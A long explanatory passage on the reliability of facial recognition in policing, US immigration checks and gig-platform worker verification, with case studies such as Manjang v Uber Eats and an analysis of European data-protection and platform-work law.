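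The number of such arrests by Reno police is disputed. The lawsuit alleges thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches, and Jager said he may have made hundreds himself. No court has established either number, and many of the people arrested may really have been the ones the businesses had banned. The department had no policy on the technology, but Jager said its custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses as identification. Filings by the city's lawyers suggest that officers considered the casino's software "so reliable" that they asked the casino to help identify suspects.

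### When a shop or casino calls the police

A private watchlist can cause problems even when the match is right. A casino or shop chooses whom to put on its list, and its reasons may be trivial or mistaken. Before acting, an officer should ask to see the stored photograph and ask when and why the business listed the person, and what that person is supposed to have done today. The officer should treat the match like a name from another police force.

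Businesses and police want different things from an alert. Fraser Sampson, a former British biometrics commissioner, told Liberty Investigates that retailers measure success by keeping offenders out, while police measure it by making arrests. He is a director of Facewatch, so he has an interest in how people judge shops' use of the technology. But his distinction is useful because a guard who only wants to prevent theft can watch a flagged customer or offer help without making an accusation.

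Asking an innocent customer to leave does less harm than arresting him, but it can still humiliate him in front of his neighbours. Sainsbury's has apologised for removing an innocent man from a supermarket after a face-recognition mix-up, according to a headline published with Clarke's *Pair lose High Court challenge against Met use of Live Facial Recognition*. Shop staff should compare the photographs and consider the customer's explanation before asking him to leave.

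### Two ways to count false alerts

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the results of each deployment. The entries from 6 January to 16 October total about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts, 17 confirmed false alerts and 1,500 arrests. The force calculates its "false alert rate" by dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gives about 0.0004%. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives about 0.6%.

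| | Faces scanned | Alerts | Confirmed false | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,880 | 17 | 1 in 270,000 | 0.6% |
| One of those deployments: Uxbridge, 1 October | 12,308 | 12 | 1 | 1 in 12,000 | 8% |
| British Transport Police trial, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | About 1 in 500,000 | 100% |

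The railway trial's only alert was false, and the trial cost more than £320,000 without leading directly to an arrest. By the police's preferred measure, false alerts per face scanned, it was still more accurate than the London deployments. That rate was low mainly because half a million people walked past without triggering an alert. Probably few of them were on the watchlist, although the software may have missed some who were.

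The false-alert rate per face measures how likely a commuter is to trigger a false alert on her way to work. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, because he is dealing with someone the software has already picked out. The police's own record wrongly gives the Uxbridge rate as 0.00008% per face, when one false alert among 12,308 faces is about 0.008%.

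London's 0.6% is still impressive, but it includes only the false alerts that police confirmed. The record lists roughly another 50 alerts as "true" but "unconfirmed". If all of these were false, the share would rise to about 2.3%. A few entries are also inconsistent, such as a King's Cross deployment with three alerts and three arrests but no true alerts.

A true alert does not always give police a reason to arrest someone. Only about half of the alerts in 2026 led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objected to an earlier set of results, saying that most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some alerts may serve another legitimate purpose, such as finding a missing person, so arrests alone are not a fair measure of success.

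The latest figures on race are older, covering September 2024 to September 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in that period. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said that the sample was very small, that the imbalance was not statistically significant, and that no false alert had led to an arrest.

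Whether chance could explain the imbalance depends on who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlist. If each false alert had a 50% chance of involving a Black person, eight or more out of ten would involve Black people about one time in 18. At 30%, that would happen about one time in 630. The force would need to publish the ethnic make-up of both groups to support its claim. Its 2026 deployment record does not include ethnicity, and it had not published its next annual report by November, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

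An officer cannot safely disregard a passport in another name just because only about one London alert in 170 is false. Suppose, to use invented figures, that nine in ten innocent people can show a genuine document, while only one wanted person in 500 carries a convincing one in somebody else's name. Among alerts where the person produced such a document, about 73% would then be false. Even if one wanted person in 50 carried one, the share would be about 21%.

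### Shaun Thompson's case

On 23 February 2024, police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who supports young people affected by violence. The software had matched him with a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

Thompson says in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment* that his passport and bank cards did not persuade the officers. The stop lasted almost 30 minutes, according to Big Brother Watch's *Met police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*. The group supported his legal challenge, so it is not a neutral source. But if he did show his passport, officers had a simple way to check his identity. Brothers may share a surname, an address and many features, but they will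 have different first names and, unless they are twins, different dates of birth. Refusing to give fingerprints is not evidence that a passport is false.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy on live recognition. They argued that it was incompatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly because it gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. It held that the policy set clear enough limits by allowing deployments only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Senior officers must also authorise deployments and assess whether they are proportionate.

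After the ruling, the police commissioner, Mark Rowley, said in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that his force was acting lawfully. But the judges considered only a policy that the force adopted in September 2024, seven months after Thompson's stop, and did not decide whether officers had treated him properly. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a separate claim about discrimination. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, says the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

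The police also paid Thompson to settle a claim for damages, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*. The group says the lawsuit led the force to remove broad categories from its watchlists, such as "associates" of other people listed. Thompson said he would appeal against the ruling.

A lawful policy still depends on officers who know how to deal with a false alert. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that in November 2026 the data-protection regulator found that the force did not refresh its live-recognition training or officially record who had completed it. The regulator still rated the force's overall data-protection arrangements "reasonable". The government plans a new law and an independent body that could pause deployments.

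### When a phone scan outweighs a birth certificate

US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search government records for their faces. The officers choose whom to scan rather than responding to a watchlist alert, but they face the same decision when the result conflicts with what the person says or shows them.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) treats a match as "definitive", according to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. He said ICE officials had told him that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, objects that this disregards the caution American police generally apply to face-recognition results.

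Testimony from an official at Customs and Border Protection, which also uses the app, supports the objection. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that agents scanned a woman twice after detaining her in a raid and got two different names, both wrong. According to The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent, lacks identity verification capability*, she was handcuffed, and an agent repositioned her head between the scans. He described the first result as a "maybe" and the second as "possible", and said he did not know which was correct. Agents kept her in detention, citing the possible match, her use of Spanish and the people she was with.

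The app can also help someone who is not carrying documents. Agents in Chicago stopped a man named Gutiérrez, who had no identification with him. He recalled that after they scanned his face, they accepted that he had been telling the truth about having papers (IBTimes UK, *ICE Facial Recognition Tech*).

A face scan that confirms what someone says is a good reason to let them go, but it is not strong enough evidence to override a birth certificate. Even a correct match only leads the officer to a record, which may be out of date or wrong about the person's citizenship. A birth certificate is direct evidence of where someone was born, though it usually has no photograph and could belong to somebody else. If the scan and the certificate conflict, the officer should check whether the certificate is genuine and belongs to the person, and look for other records of the person's identity.

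## When an applicant or worker fails a face check

A worker who fails a face check can lose her income within minutes and may never speak to anyone about it, though she does not face jail. She has to show that she is the person in the photograph, which is the opposite of what a police suspect has to show.

### Where employers use face matching

| Use | What the software compares | What the employer fears |
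|---|---|---|
| Application | A selfie with the photograph on a passport or licence | Someone applies with another person's documents |
| Remote interview | The face on the call with the applicant's document, and later with whoever turns up for work | A more skilled friend takes the interview |
| Search for duplicate or banned workers | The applicant's photograph with a gallery of current or dismissed workers | A dismissed worker returns under a new name |
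| Clocking in | The face at a terminal with one employee's photograph, or with the whole staff's | A colleague clocks in for someone who is absent |
| Selfie check on a platform | A new selfie with the photograph on the account | The account holder lets somebody else do the work |

When a search for duplicate or banned workers wrongly matches an applicant with somebody else, the employer has to compare dates of birth, document numbers and work histories. A sharper selfie will not help the applicant, because she will still look like the other person.

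Employers have good reasons to check workers' faces. Passengers get into a stranger's car because the platform has vetted the driver, and the vetting is worthless if someone else is driving. CBS News' *If you don't have a license, there's no problem* describes how reporters answered advertisements on Facebook Marketplace and found people offering to rent delivery accounts to anyone without a driving licence. In test orders described in CBS News' *Who's really at your door?* (2026), one driver in four did not match the photograph in the app.

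Biometric Update's *ID renting big problem for gig economy* reports a survey in which one in four gig workers had rented out or sold access to an account. TransUnion, which published the survey, sells identity checks, so it benefits from an alarming figure. But workers clearly do rent out and sell access to accounts, and Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats increased their face checks in Britain after newspapers exposed the practice.

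California's regulator has received only five complaints in two years about Uber and Lyft drivers who used stolen identities. That count is weak evidence of how common the practice is, since a passenger may not notice and an account holder who is renting out the account will not complain.

Face checks stop only some of this. One seller told the CBS reporters that all he needed was a photograph without filters. If a seller puts the renter's own picture on an account, the renter will pass every selfie check, while an honest courier with an old picture may fail.

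### Why most flagged workers may be genuine

In this invented example, a platform runs 100,000 selfie checks, each on a different worker. Impostors take 100 of the selfies. The software wrongly rejects 0.5% of the genuine workers, which is about 500 people. Even if it catches every impostor, the share of flagged people who are genuine is

$$\frac{99{,}900 \times 0.005}{99{,}900 \times 0.005 + 100} \approx \frac{500}{600} \approx 83\%$$

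About five in six people the software flags are who they say they are. The share is higher if the software misses some impostors. The platform could truthfully advertise that its check accepts 99.5% of genuine workers, yet a support agent who assumed a flagged courier was cheating would usually be wrong.

The share of flagged people who are genuine depends heavily on how common impostors are. With 1,000 impostors instead of 100, only about a third of the people flagged would be genuine. If one in four people were impostors, or 25,000, about 97% of those flagged would be impostors even if the software caught only half of them.

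The CBS and TransUnion figures don't show which case is closer to the truth, because neither measures who takes the selfie. The survey counted people who had ever rented out an account. A stranger at the customer's door may be using an account whose owner passed the check at home and then handed over the phone. A platform can find its own base rate by verifying the identities of a random sample of flagged workers, either from documents or in person.

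### Why three failures are not three pieces of evidence

When a genuine worker fails several face checks in a row, the failures usually share a cause. The software compares every new selfie with the same stored photograph, and a courier may take every selfie in the same dark stairwell. A manager who reasons that a genuine worker fails one check in 200, and so would fail three in a row only once in eight million times, is assuming that each failure has a separate cause.

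Suppose 400 of the 500 genuine workers in the example failed because their stored photographs are too old or poor ever to match, and the other 100 failed because of a temporary problem, such as glare. Everyone who was flagged tries twice more. Nearly all of the 100 pass, and the 400 fail all three checks, along with at most 100 impostors. At least four in five of the people who failed three times are still genuine. The retries cleared some genuine workers but gave the platform almost no new reason to suspect the people who kept failing.

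Some people fail repeatedly because of their faces. Before comparing any photographs, an app may run liveness detection, which looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. Some versions require the person to blink, smile or turn their head. Che (2026), in *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers*, points out that acid attack survivors, people with craniofacial conditions and people healing from surgery can fail at this stage. In a survey of adults with facial differences, 58% of those who had tried passport e-gates said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. One liveness product had a false rejection rate of 0.14% in laboratory certification, but its certificate gives no separate figure for people with facial differences. Software with a low average rate can still reject a few people nearly every time.

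A second failure is more informative if the platform first changes whatever probably caused the original one. Suppose a courier takes a selfie in a dim stairwell and it fails to match her old account photograph. The platform can ask for a selfie taken in daylight and compare it with her passport instead. If that check also fails, the old photograph and the poor light can't be the reason, though the algorithm could still be at fault.

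Keeping old failures on file creates a different problem, because chance failures add up. Suppose a courier takes a selfie before each of 250 shifts a year and has a 0.5% chance of failing each check by bad luck. She has about a 36% chance of failing at least twice in the year. A rule that removes people after two failures, however far apart, would eventually remove most honest full-time couriers unless someone corrected the errors.

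### Pa Edrissa Manjang and Uber Eats

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black man of African descent, began delivering for Uber Eats in November 2019. Uber later required its couriers to take selfies for comparison with their account photographs. His claim for race discrimination, harassment and victimisation led to two detailed Employment Tribunal rulings, *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) and *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023). Both came before any trial, so they set out each side's allegations, not a court's findings.

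At 9.13 pm on 30 April 2021, Uber emailed Manjang to tell him he was permanently suspended for sharing his account "on multiple occasions". Shortly before midnight, it sent another message telling him that he had failed a facial recognition check. He replied that he had shared nothing, that the algorithm seemed racist and that a person should look at his photographs. The next morning Uber cited "continued mismatches" and repeated its decision. An agent named Ken told him that Uber would never discriminate, but did not reopen the account.

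Manjang concluded that software had rejected his face, but Uber told the tribunal that the software never had. By Uber's account, couriers could choose a computer check or a human one. If the computer rejected a selfie, three people reviewed it. A human check also used three reviewers, and Uber recorded a failure only if at least two of them found a mismatch. Between September 2020 and 27 April 2021, Manjang completed 43 checks. He passed all 36 computer checks and all but one of the human checks.

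The exception was a selfie from 1 December 2020. Couriers could let someone else deliver if they gave Uber that person's details, so Uber then asked him to register a substitute. When he registered nobody, Uber recorded a "first verification failure". A courier who had taken the selfie himself could not honestly comply, because there was no substitute to register.

On 28 and 29 April, Uber's systems flagged four login attempts because the device, place and time suggested that more than one person might be using the account. Uber later explained that under one of its rules, four such flags plus one past face-check failure led to deactivation. The December mistake therefore counted again five months later. His successful checks did not count in his favour, even those he passed in the days just before Uber removed him. The four flags may not have been independent, since one new phone or a faulty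 location signal could have set off all of them.

Uber said that this rule was not fully automated, because a person had verified the earlier selfie or the courier could have chosen to have a person verify it. But a person who checked a photograph in December could not have considered logins from April.

Uber restored Manjang's account on 16 September 2021 without telling him. It said it could no longer confirm the December failure because it had removed the selfie for privacy reasons. Staff later recovered the picture, found it dark, and decided it probably showed Manjang. Uber also admitted his complaint had never reached the team responsible for such reviews. The support teams that answered him could not see the face-check records, and Uber could not establish what review, if any, had followed his complaint.

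Manjang's lawyers argued that Uber's record left out selfies that the app had rejected and made him retake. Uber's witness replied that those pictures were unclear, that no check had run on them, and that they had no consequences for the courier. The lawyers also said that Uber made Manjang take more selfies than his white colleagues, and that human reviewers can be biased too. They asked for pass rates and for details of the reviewers' training and ethnic backgrounds.

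In 2022 Judge A. Frazer refused to dismiss the claim, and in 2023 she largely confirmed that decision. She wanted a full hearing on how far face recognition had contributed to the deactivation, and on why Uber had asked for so many photographs in the days before it. The hearing was due in November 2024, but the two sides settled in March of that year, according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The Commission, Britain's equality regulator, had helped to pay for the case. Manjang still worked for Uber Eats when the case settled.

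The parties continued to disagree. James Farrar of the campaign group Worker Info Exchange had said in a statement published by the drivers' union ADCU that the technology misidentified Manjang and that Uber singled him out for excessive checks because of his ethnicity. Uber told The Sunday Post that its checks include "robust human review". In *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*, employment lawyer Rigg (2024) notes that the settlement left untested whether the software was biased.

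Even by Uber's own account, three people reviewed a dark photograph, and nobody who could see the records looked again when the worker protested. Their decision was probably wrong. A platform can offer human review at every stage and still remove a genuine worker.

### What to do after a failed check

1. Let the worker try again in better light, without a hat or sunglasses.
2. Offer another way to prove identity, such as showing a passport on a video call or visiting an office.
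3. Have a trained person compare the images without knowing the software's answer.
4. Keep the worker's access or pay in place where the risk to others allows it.
5. Tell her what failed and what happens next.
6. Hear her explanation.
7. Have someone with authority to restore the account decide, and record the reasons.
8. Replace the stored photograph if it caused the problem, and cancel the recorded failure.

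A worker who still fails after two retries is probably failing for a reason that more selfies won't fix, and she needs another way to prove her identity. That alternative has to be available to people who cannot use the camera at all. India's Supreme Court ordered alternatives to blink-based checks in 2025, according to Che, and the American government's Login.gov lets people prove their identity in person.

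A reviewer who receives only failed checks knows the software's answer before she opens the file, even if the company has removed the heading that gives it. To hide the answer, the company should mix in pairs of images that the software accepted.

Whether the worker can keep working in the meantime depends on the job. A warehouse supervisor who knows his staff can see who has arrived, so nobody should lose a shift over a failed clock-in. A food courier can usually finish the day while the platform checks. If the platform stops her, it should pay for the lost time once she proves who she is. In the invented example, paying each of the 500 genuine workers £80 for a lost day would cost £40,000, or 40p per check. If the platform won't pay that, those 500 people each lose a day's pay to protect everybody else.

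Workers can lose weeks of earnings when a platform closes their accounts, as happened in Australia. Uber closed one driver's account in December 2025, saying the driver had failed a background check, and reopened it nearly ten weeks later. The country's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission (2026), ordered Uber to compensate the driver for lost earnings. In an earlier case, Uber argued that restoring a driver's access left nothing more to decide, but the Commission (2025) held that it could still order back pay. Neither driver had failed a face check, but a worker who fails one loses money in the same way.

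The explanation to the worker should not presume guilt. One British courier told Wired that the selfie check rejected him after he shaved off his beard for a job interview. Uber gave him 24 hours to provide details of the person replacing him or lose his job, as Biometric Update's *Uber workers allege flawed face biometrics prompted their firing* recounts. He was one of 14 workers who told Wired that they had lost their work in this way. A better message from an invented platform might read:

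> Your selfie at 17:42 today did not match the photograph on your account, which dates from March 2019. You can see both images here. Poor light or a change in your appearance can cause this, and we have not concluded that anyone else used your account. You can finish today's deliveries. By Friday evening, please take another selfie in daylight, or book a short video call and show us your passport or driving licence. If you can't do either, please ring the number below and we will find another way. Amira Shah will make the decision, and you can send her anything you want her to consider.

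Vague notices are hard to answer. In another Australian case, Uber told a driver only that people had reported him for "multiple instances of discrimination", and removed him two weeks later. A commissioner criticised the notices, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber also said it had reviewed an earlier complaint against him, but produced no evidence of what the review involved.

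Whoever decides the case should consider everything that has happened since the flag. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* (2026) describes a courier, Umair Ayyub, who raised his rating above the required 85% after a final warning. Uber's system removed him anyway, and the Fair Work Commission ordered the company to take him back. Similarly, a courier who fails a face check and then shows her passport should not later lose her account because a rule still counts the failure.

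A missed deadline is not an admission of guilt, since the worker may be ill or have lost access to her messages. But if she has clearly received the request, has had several practical ways to prove her identity and has used none of them, the platform can reasonably close her account.

The new photograph should go on the account only after she has proved her identity in another way. Otherwise an impostor could fail a check, ask for a correction and replace the owner's photograph with his own.

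Platforms should be careful about treating a low rate of successful appeals as evidence that their decisions were right, because the appeals process may be missing mistakes. In Chicago, ride-hailing companies reinstated fewer than 4% of the more than 30,000 drivers they had removed, according to *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026). *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work* (Dumesnil, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey in which over a third of gig workers had lost access at least once, and nearly half of those cases turned out to be mistakes. Both figures cover removals for any reason, and they may describe quite different groups.

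### When an applicant fails

An applicant is in a weaker position than a courier, because the employer has no record of her past work and can easily move on to the next candidate. The employer should hold the vacancy or the interview slot while she proves her identity. If the interview is due in ten minutes, it can go ahead if she agrees to show her documents before receiving an offer.

The person who interviews an applicant does not need to know that the software flagged her. If he knew, he might read ordinary nerves as a sign of fraud, and he can do nothing about the check. Someone else can deal with her documents and tell him only whether the appointment may proceed.

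If the employer suspects that a friend took the interview in the applicant's place, comparing faces is only one way to find out. The employer can also invite the applicant to a second conversation, with her passport in view, and ask her about the answers given in the first. Someone who did the interview herself should be able to explain them.

### When immediate suspension is justified

A platform can justify stopping someone at once if an impostor could do serious harm before the check is finished. The clearest case is a driver about to carry passengers, because an unvetted impostor would be alone in the car with them. Even then, the platform needs only a short block until the driver completes a video call. If nobody is available to take the call at night, the driver will lose a shift over a check that should last ten minutes, and the platform should pay the driver for that shift.

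A longer suspension needs evidence beyond the mismatch, such as reports from two passengers that the driver was not the man in the picture, or a message from the account holder saying that someone stole his login. The platform also has good reason to keep a driver suspended if he refuses every quick way of proving who he is.

A platform should not call a failed check fraud until it has that evidence. Uber argued before the Fair Work Commission that Australia's code on fair deactivation did not cover its removal of a driver accused of sexual misconduct, which he denied, because the case involved serious misconduct. A platform that called every failed selfie fraud could try the same argument to avoid giving workers notice and a hearing, even though most of them may be who they say they are.

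### When a worker is arrested because of a false match

An employer may also have to respond to a face match that it had no part in. In June 2021, Kimberlee Williams was accompanying her daughter on a DoorDash delivery to a military base in Oklahoma when guards checked her identity and found warrants for bank frauds in Maryland that she had not committed. She spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU, say that she lost her job because of the arrest and is still trying to recover five years later. They do not say what her employer knew. Williams learned only later that the case began with a face search.

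An employer in that position should treat the arrest as an accusation and find out what supports it. The worker's lawyer may know where and when the crime happened, and whether anything besides her face connects her to it. If the only evidence besides the face match is that a detective or a witness thought she looked like the culprit, the case may be very weak, and a manager's own comparison of the photographs will not strengthen it.

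The employer may also have the evidence that clears her. Alain Vizcay Osorio and Robert Dillon both had their charges dropped after showing they had been at work. Timesheets, door logs, delivery records and messages sent from a work computer can show that someone was hundreds of miles from a crime. The employer should preserve these records as soon as it hears of the arrest, before routine deletion, and give them to her lawyer promptly. In a case like Williams's, that could shorten a stay in jail by months.

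A small business cannot always leave a post empty for half a year, but it can hire a temporary replacement and keep the worker's job open on unpaid leave, which costs much less than paid leave. If the worker is out on bail and the charge bears directly on her job, as when a bank clerk is accused of fraud, the business can move her to other duties or put her on paid leave until the facts are clearer.

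Once prosecutors drop the charges against a worker, she should return to her job without a mark on her employment record. The arrest may still appear when she applies for work elsewhere, so an employer that finds it should ask how the case ended and what the evidence was before turning her down.

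## What the law gives applicants and workers

In Europe, a courier who fails a face check can often demand a human decision and an explanation, because data-protection law covers applicants and self-employed workers as well as employees. In the United States she usually can't. Some states require an employer to get her consent before scanning her face, but few let her challenge the result.

### A decision by a human being

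Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone. It covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone about as seriously, such as closing a driver's account or rejecting a job application. The article is worded as a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, but *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) explains that an adviser to the EU's highest court read it as a general prohibition. On that reading, a worker is protected even if she has never invoked the article.

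An employer may still let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The rule is stricter for face checks, because the GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify someone. The employer cannot rely on the contract exception and needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent counts only if the worker is free to refuse, which she rarely is when refusing would mean losing the job. A platform that closes accounts over failed face checks therefore usually needs a person to make the decision.

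The employer must also be able to prove that this person actually made the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined such a claim in April 2023, in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they had to consider other facts as well as the software's alert. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, both had to agree before Uber closed an account.

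A lower court had accepted this in 2021 as "meaningful human intervention". Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, point out that the drivers had not contested Uber's description. The appeal court reversed the decision for three of the four, finding that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". It gave several reasons:

- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions.
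- It did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge they had.
- There was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side.
- Its messages to them named no specific conduct.
- Its own privacy statement said that it used automated decisions to deactivate users for fraud.

The remaining driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review", and added that the rulings concerned only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

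None of the four cases depended on a face check. Uber's accusations included irregular trips and manipulating the app (UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021)). In a separate Amsterdam case, in April 2021, a court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers and pay them more than €100,000 in total. Uber had accused them of fraud, including account sharing, which its face checks are meant to detect (UNLEASH's *HR tech gone wrong?* (2021)). But Uber had not contested the drivers' claim, so the court ruled by default and did not examine whether a face check had been right. Uber would not tell ITV News how often its checks made mistakes or how many drivers had lost their jobs over them.

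The appeal ruling still matters for face checks because it shows what evidence a platform needs. A log showing that two agents clicked "confirm" 40 seconds after an alert would not be enough. The platform would have a much better case if its records showed that an agent with the power to restore the account had compared both photographs, read the courier's explanation and checked her delivery history.

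The timing of the review matters too. Uber said people had reviewed Pa Edrissa Manjang's failed selfie, but that review took place five months before it closed his account. Under the Amsterdam court's reasoning, a review that early would probably not have made the closure a human decision.

Article 22 may also apply to an employer that simply follows a score from an outside company. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The case did not involve faces, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that supplies face-match scores if its customers nearly always reject the people it flags.

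Regulators can enforce Article 22 without waiting for a worker to sue. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for deactivating drivers without any human involvement, after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the violations involved temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. Uber has appealed (Vimal, *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*, 2026).

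### What changed in Britain

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Employers now have more freedom to let software make important decisions, provided they tell the person affected about the decision and let her respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

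That extra freedom mostly does not apply to face checks. A decision based even partly on specially protected data, such as biometric data used for identification, may not be fully automated without explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. If the employer relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. So a British platform may be able to automate a suspension for late deliveries, but it must meet these stricter conditions to automate one for a failed selfie check.

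### The EU's rules for platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or close the account of someone who works through a platform. The rule covers self-employed couriers as well as employees and, unlike Article 22, has no exception for consent. The platform must give the people who oversee its systems the training and authority to override those systems, and it may not punish them for doing so.

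Read literally, the rule also covers a lockout of a few minutes after a driver fails an app's selfie check. A platform might argue that asking for another selfie does not restrict the account. That argument is plausible if the driver can simply try again, but weak if she cannot accept rides until support staff arrive in the morning.

The EU Platform Work Directive works mainly through national laws, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass. Some started late. Germany's labour ministry had published no draft by 28 September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Hungary had taken no steps when the law firm CMS wrote its undated guide, *From gig to guarantee*. Ireland had begun work on a law by March, according to Arthur Cox's *A Practical Roadmap For Employer Compliance With The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

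A courier's rights under the directive depend on whether her country has written it into national law. If the country has missed the deadline for doing so, she generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform. She can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with it, and in some circumstances she can claim compensation from the state. The GDPR applies in either case.

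### Reasons

If software alone made the decision, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the worker to meaningful information about how it was made and its consequences. Uber argued in an Amsterdam court that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help people evade the checks. According to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer, the court found that withholding the information was disproportionate to the harm that unexplained dismissals do to workers.

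In October 2023 another Amsterdam judge found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to two of the drivers who had won the right to an explanation. Uber had sent them more details about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the software's part. Penalties of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account of the case by the drivers' union, ADCU.

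If a person genuinely made the decision, this right to an explanation of the software doesn't apply, but the worker can still ask for her personal data. For a face check, she should request:

- both photographs, and the date of each;
- the similarity score and the threshold;
- the reviewers' notes and any earlier failures on her account;
- the messages between support staff about her case.

Employers normally have a month to answer, and they can withhold some material to protect other people's rights. She should make the request straight away and ask the company not to delete the images.

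The Platform Work Directive also gives stronger rights here. A platform must explain even decisions that software only supported, and provide a contact person who can discuss them. If it restricts, suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, which makes it harder to change them later. In Manjang's case, the reasons Uber gave him seemed to differ from those in its legal defence. In Pinsent Masons' *Uber case a reminder of dangers of potentially discriminatory AI*, employment lawyer Anne Sammon attributed this to a lack of clear processes.

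### A way to contest the decision

When Article 22 allows an employer to automate a decision based on a contract or consent, the employer must still let the worker give her side and ask for a person to intervene. She can contest the decision even if she consented to the face check. The employer should be able to show that she had a way to do this that someone monitored, and what was done with her response.

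Under the directive, anyone who works through a platform, employee or not, can ask it to review a decision that software made or supported. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks, with precise reasons. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, when that is no longer possible, compensate her for the damage. Two weeks is a long time for someone paid by the delivery, so she still needs a quicker way to prove her identity.

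### Another way to prove identity

An employer that relies on consent for face checks has to offer workers a real alternative, although no European law expressly gives every worker the right to refuse. In 2024 Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. The company had not shown that it needed biometrics when less intrusive methods such as ID cards were available, and it had not offered staff a clear way to opt out.

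A ride-hailing platform has a better argument for checking faces than a leisure centre, because passengers need to know who is driving and a driver could borrow someone else's ID card. The platform would still have to explain why a driver who cannot pass the selfie check could not show a passport on a video call instead.

Disability law gives some workers a more specific right. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and it generally treats a severe disfigurement as a disability. If a worker repeatedly fails face-recognition checks because of a facial difference, her employer would probably have to let her prove her identity another way. EU law also requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation for disabled people.

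The Platform Work Directive bars a platform from using its automated systems to establish a worker's identity by comparing her biometric data with a database of other people's. The ban applies from the start of recruitment, and it rules out checking a new courier's face against a gallery of banned workers. The platform may still compare her selfie with her own earlier photograph if the GDPR permits it.

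### When a check fails one racial group more often

A courier can have a discrimination claim even if nobody intended to treat her differently because of her race. Under the Equality Act, a rule that applies to everyone can be indirect discrimination if it disadvantages one group and the employer cannot justify it. In a claim over face checks, she would need to show that:

1. the platform requires workers to pass the check;
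2. the check puts people of her race at a particular disadvantage compared with others;
3. it put her at that disadvantage too.

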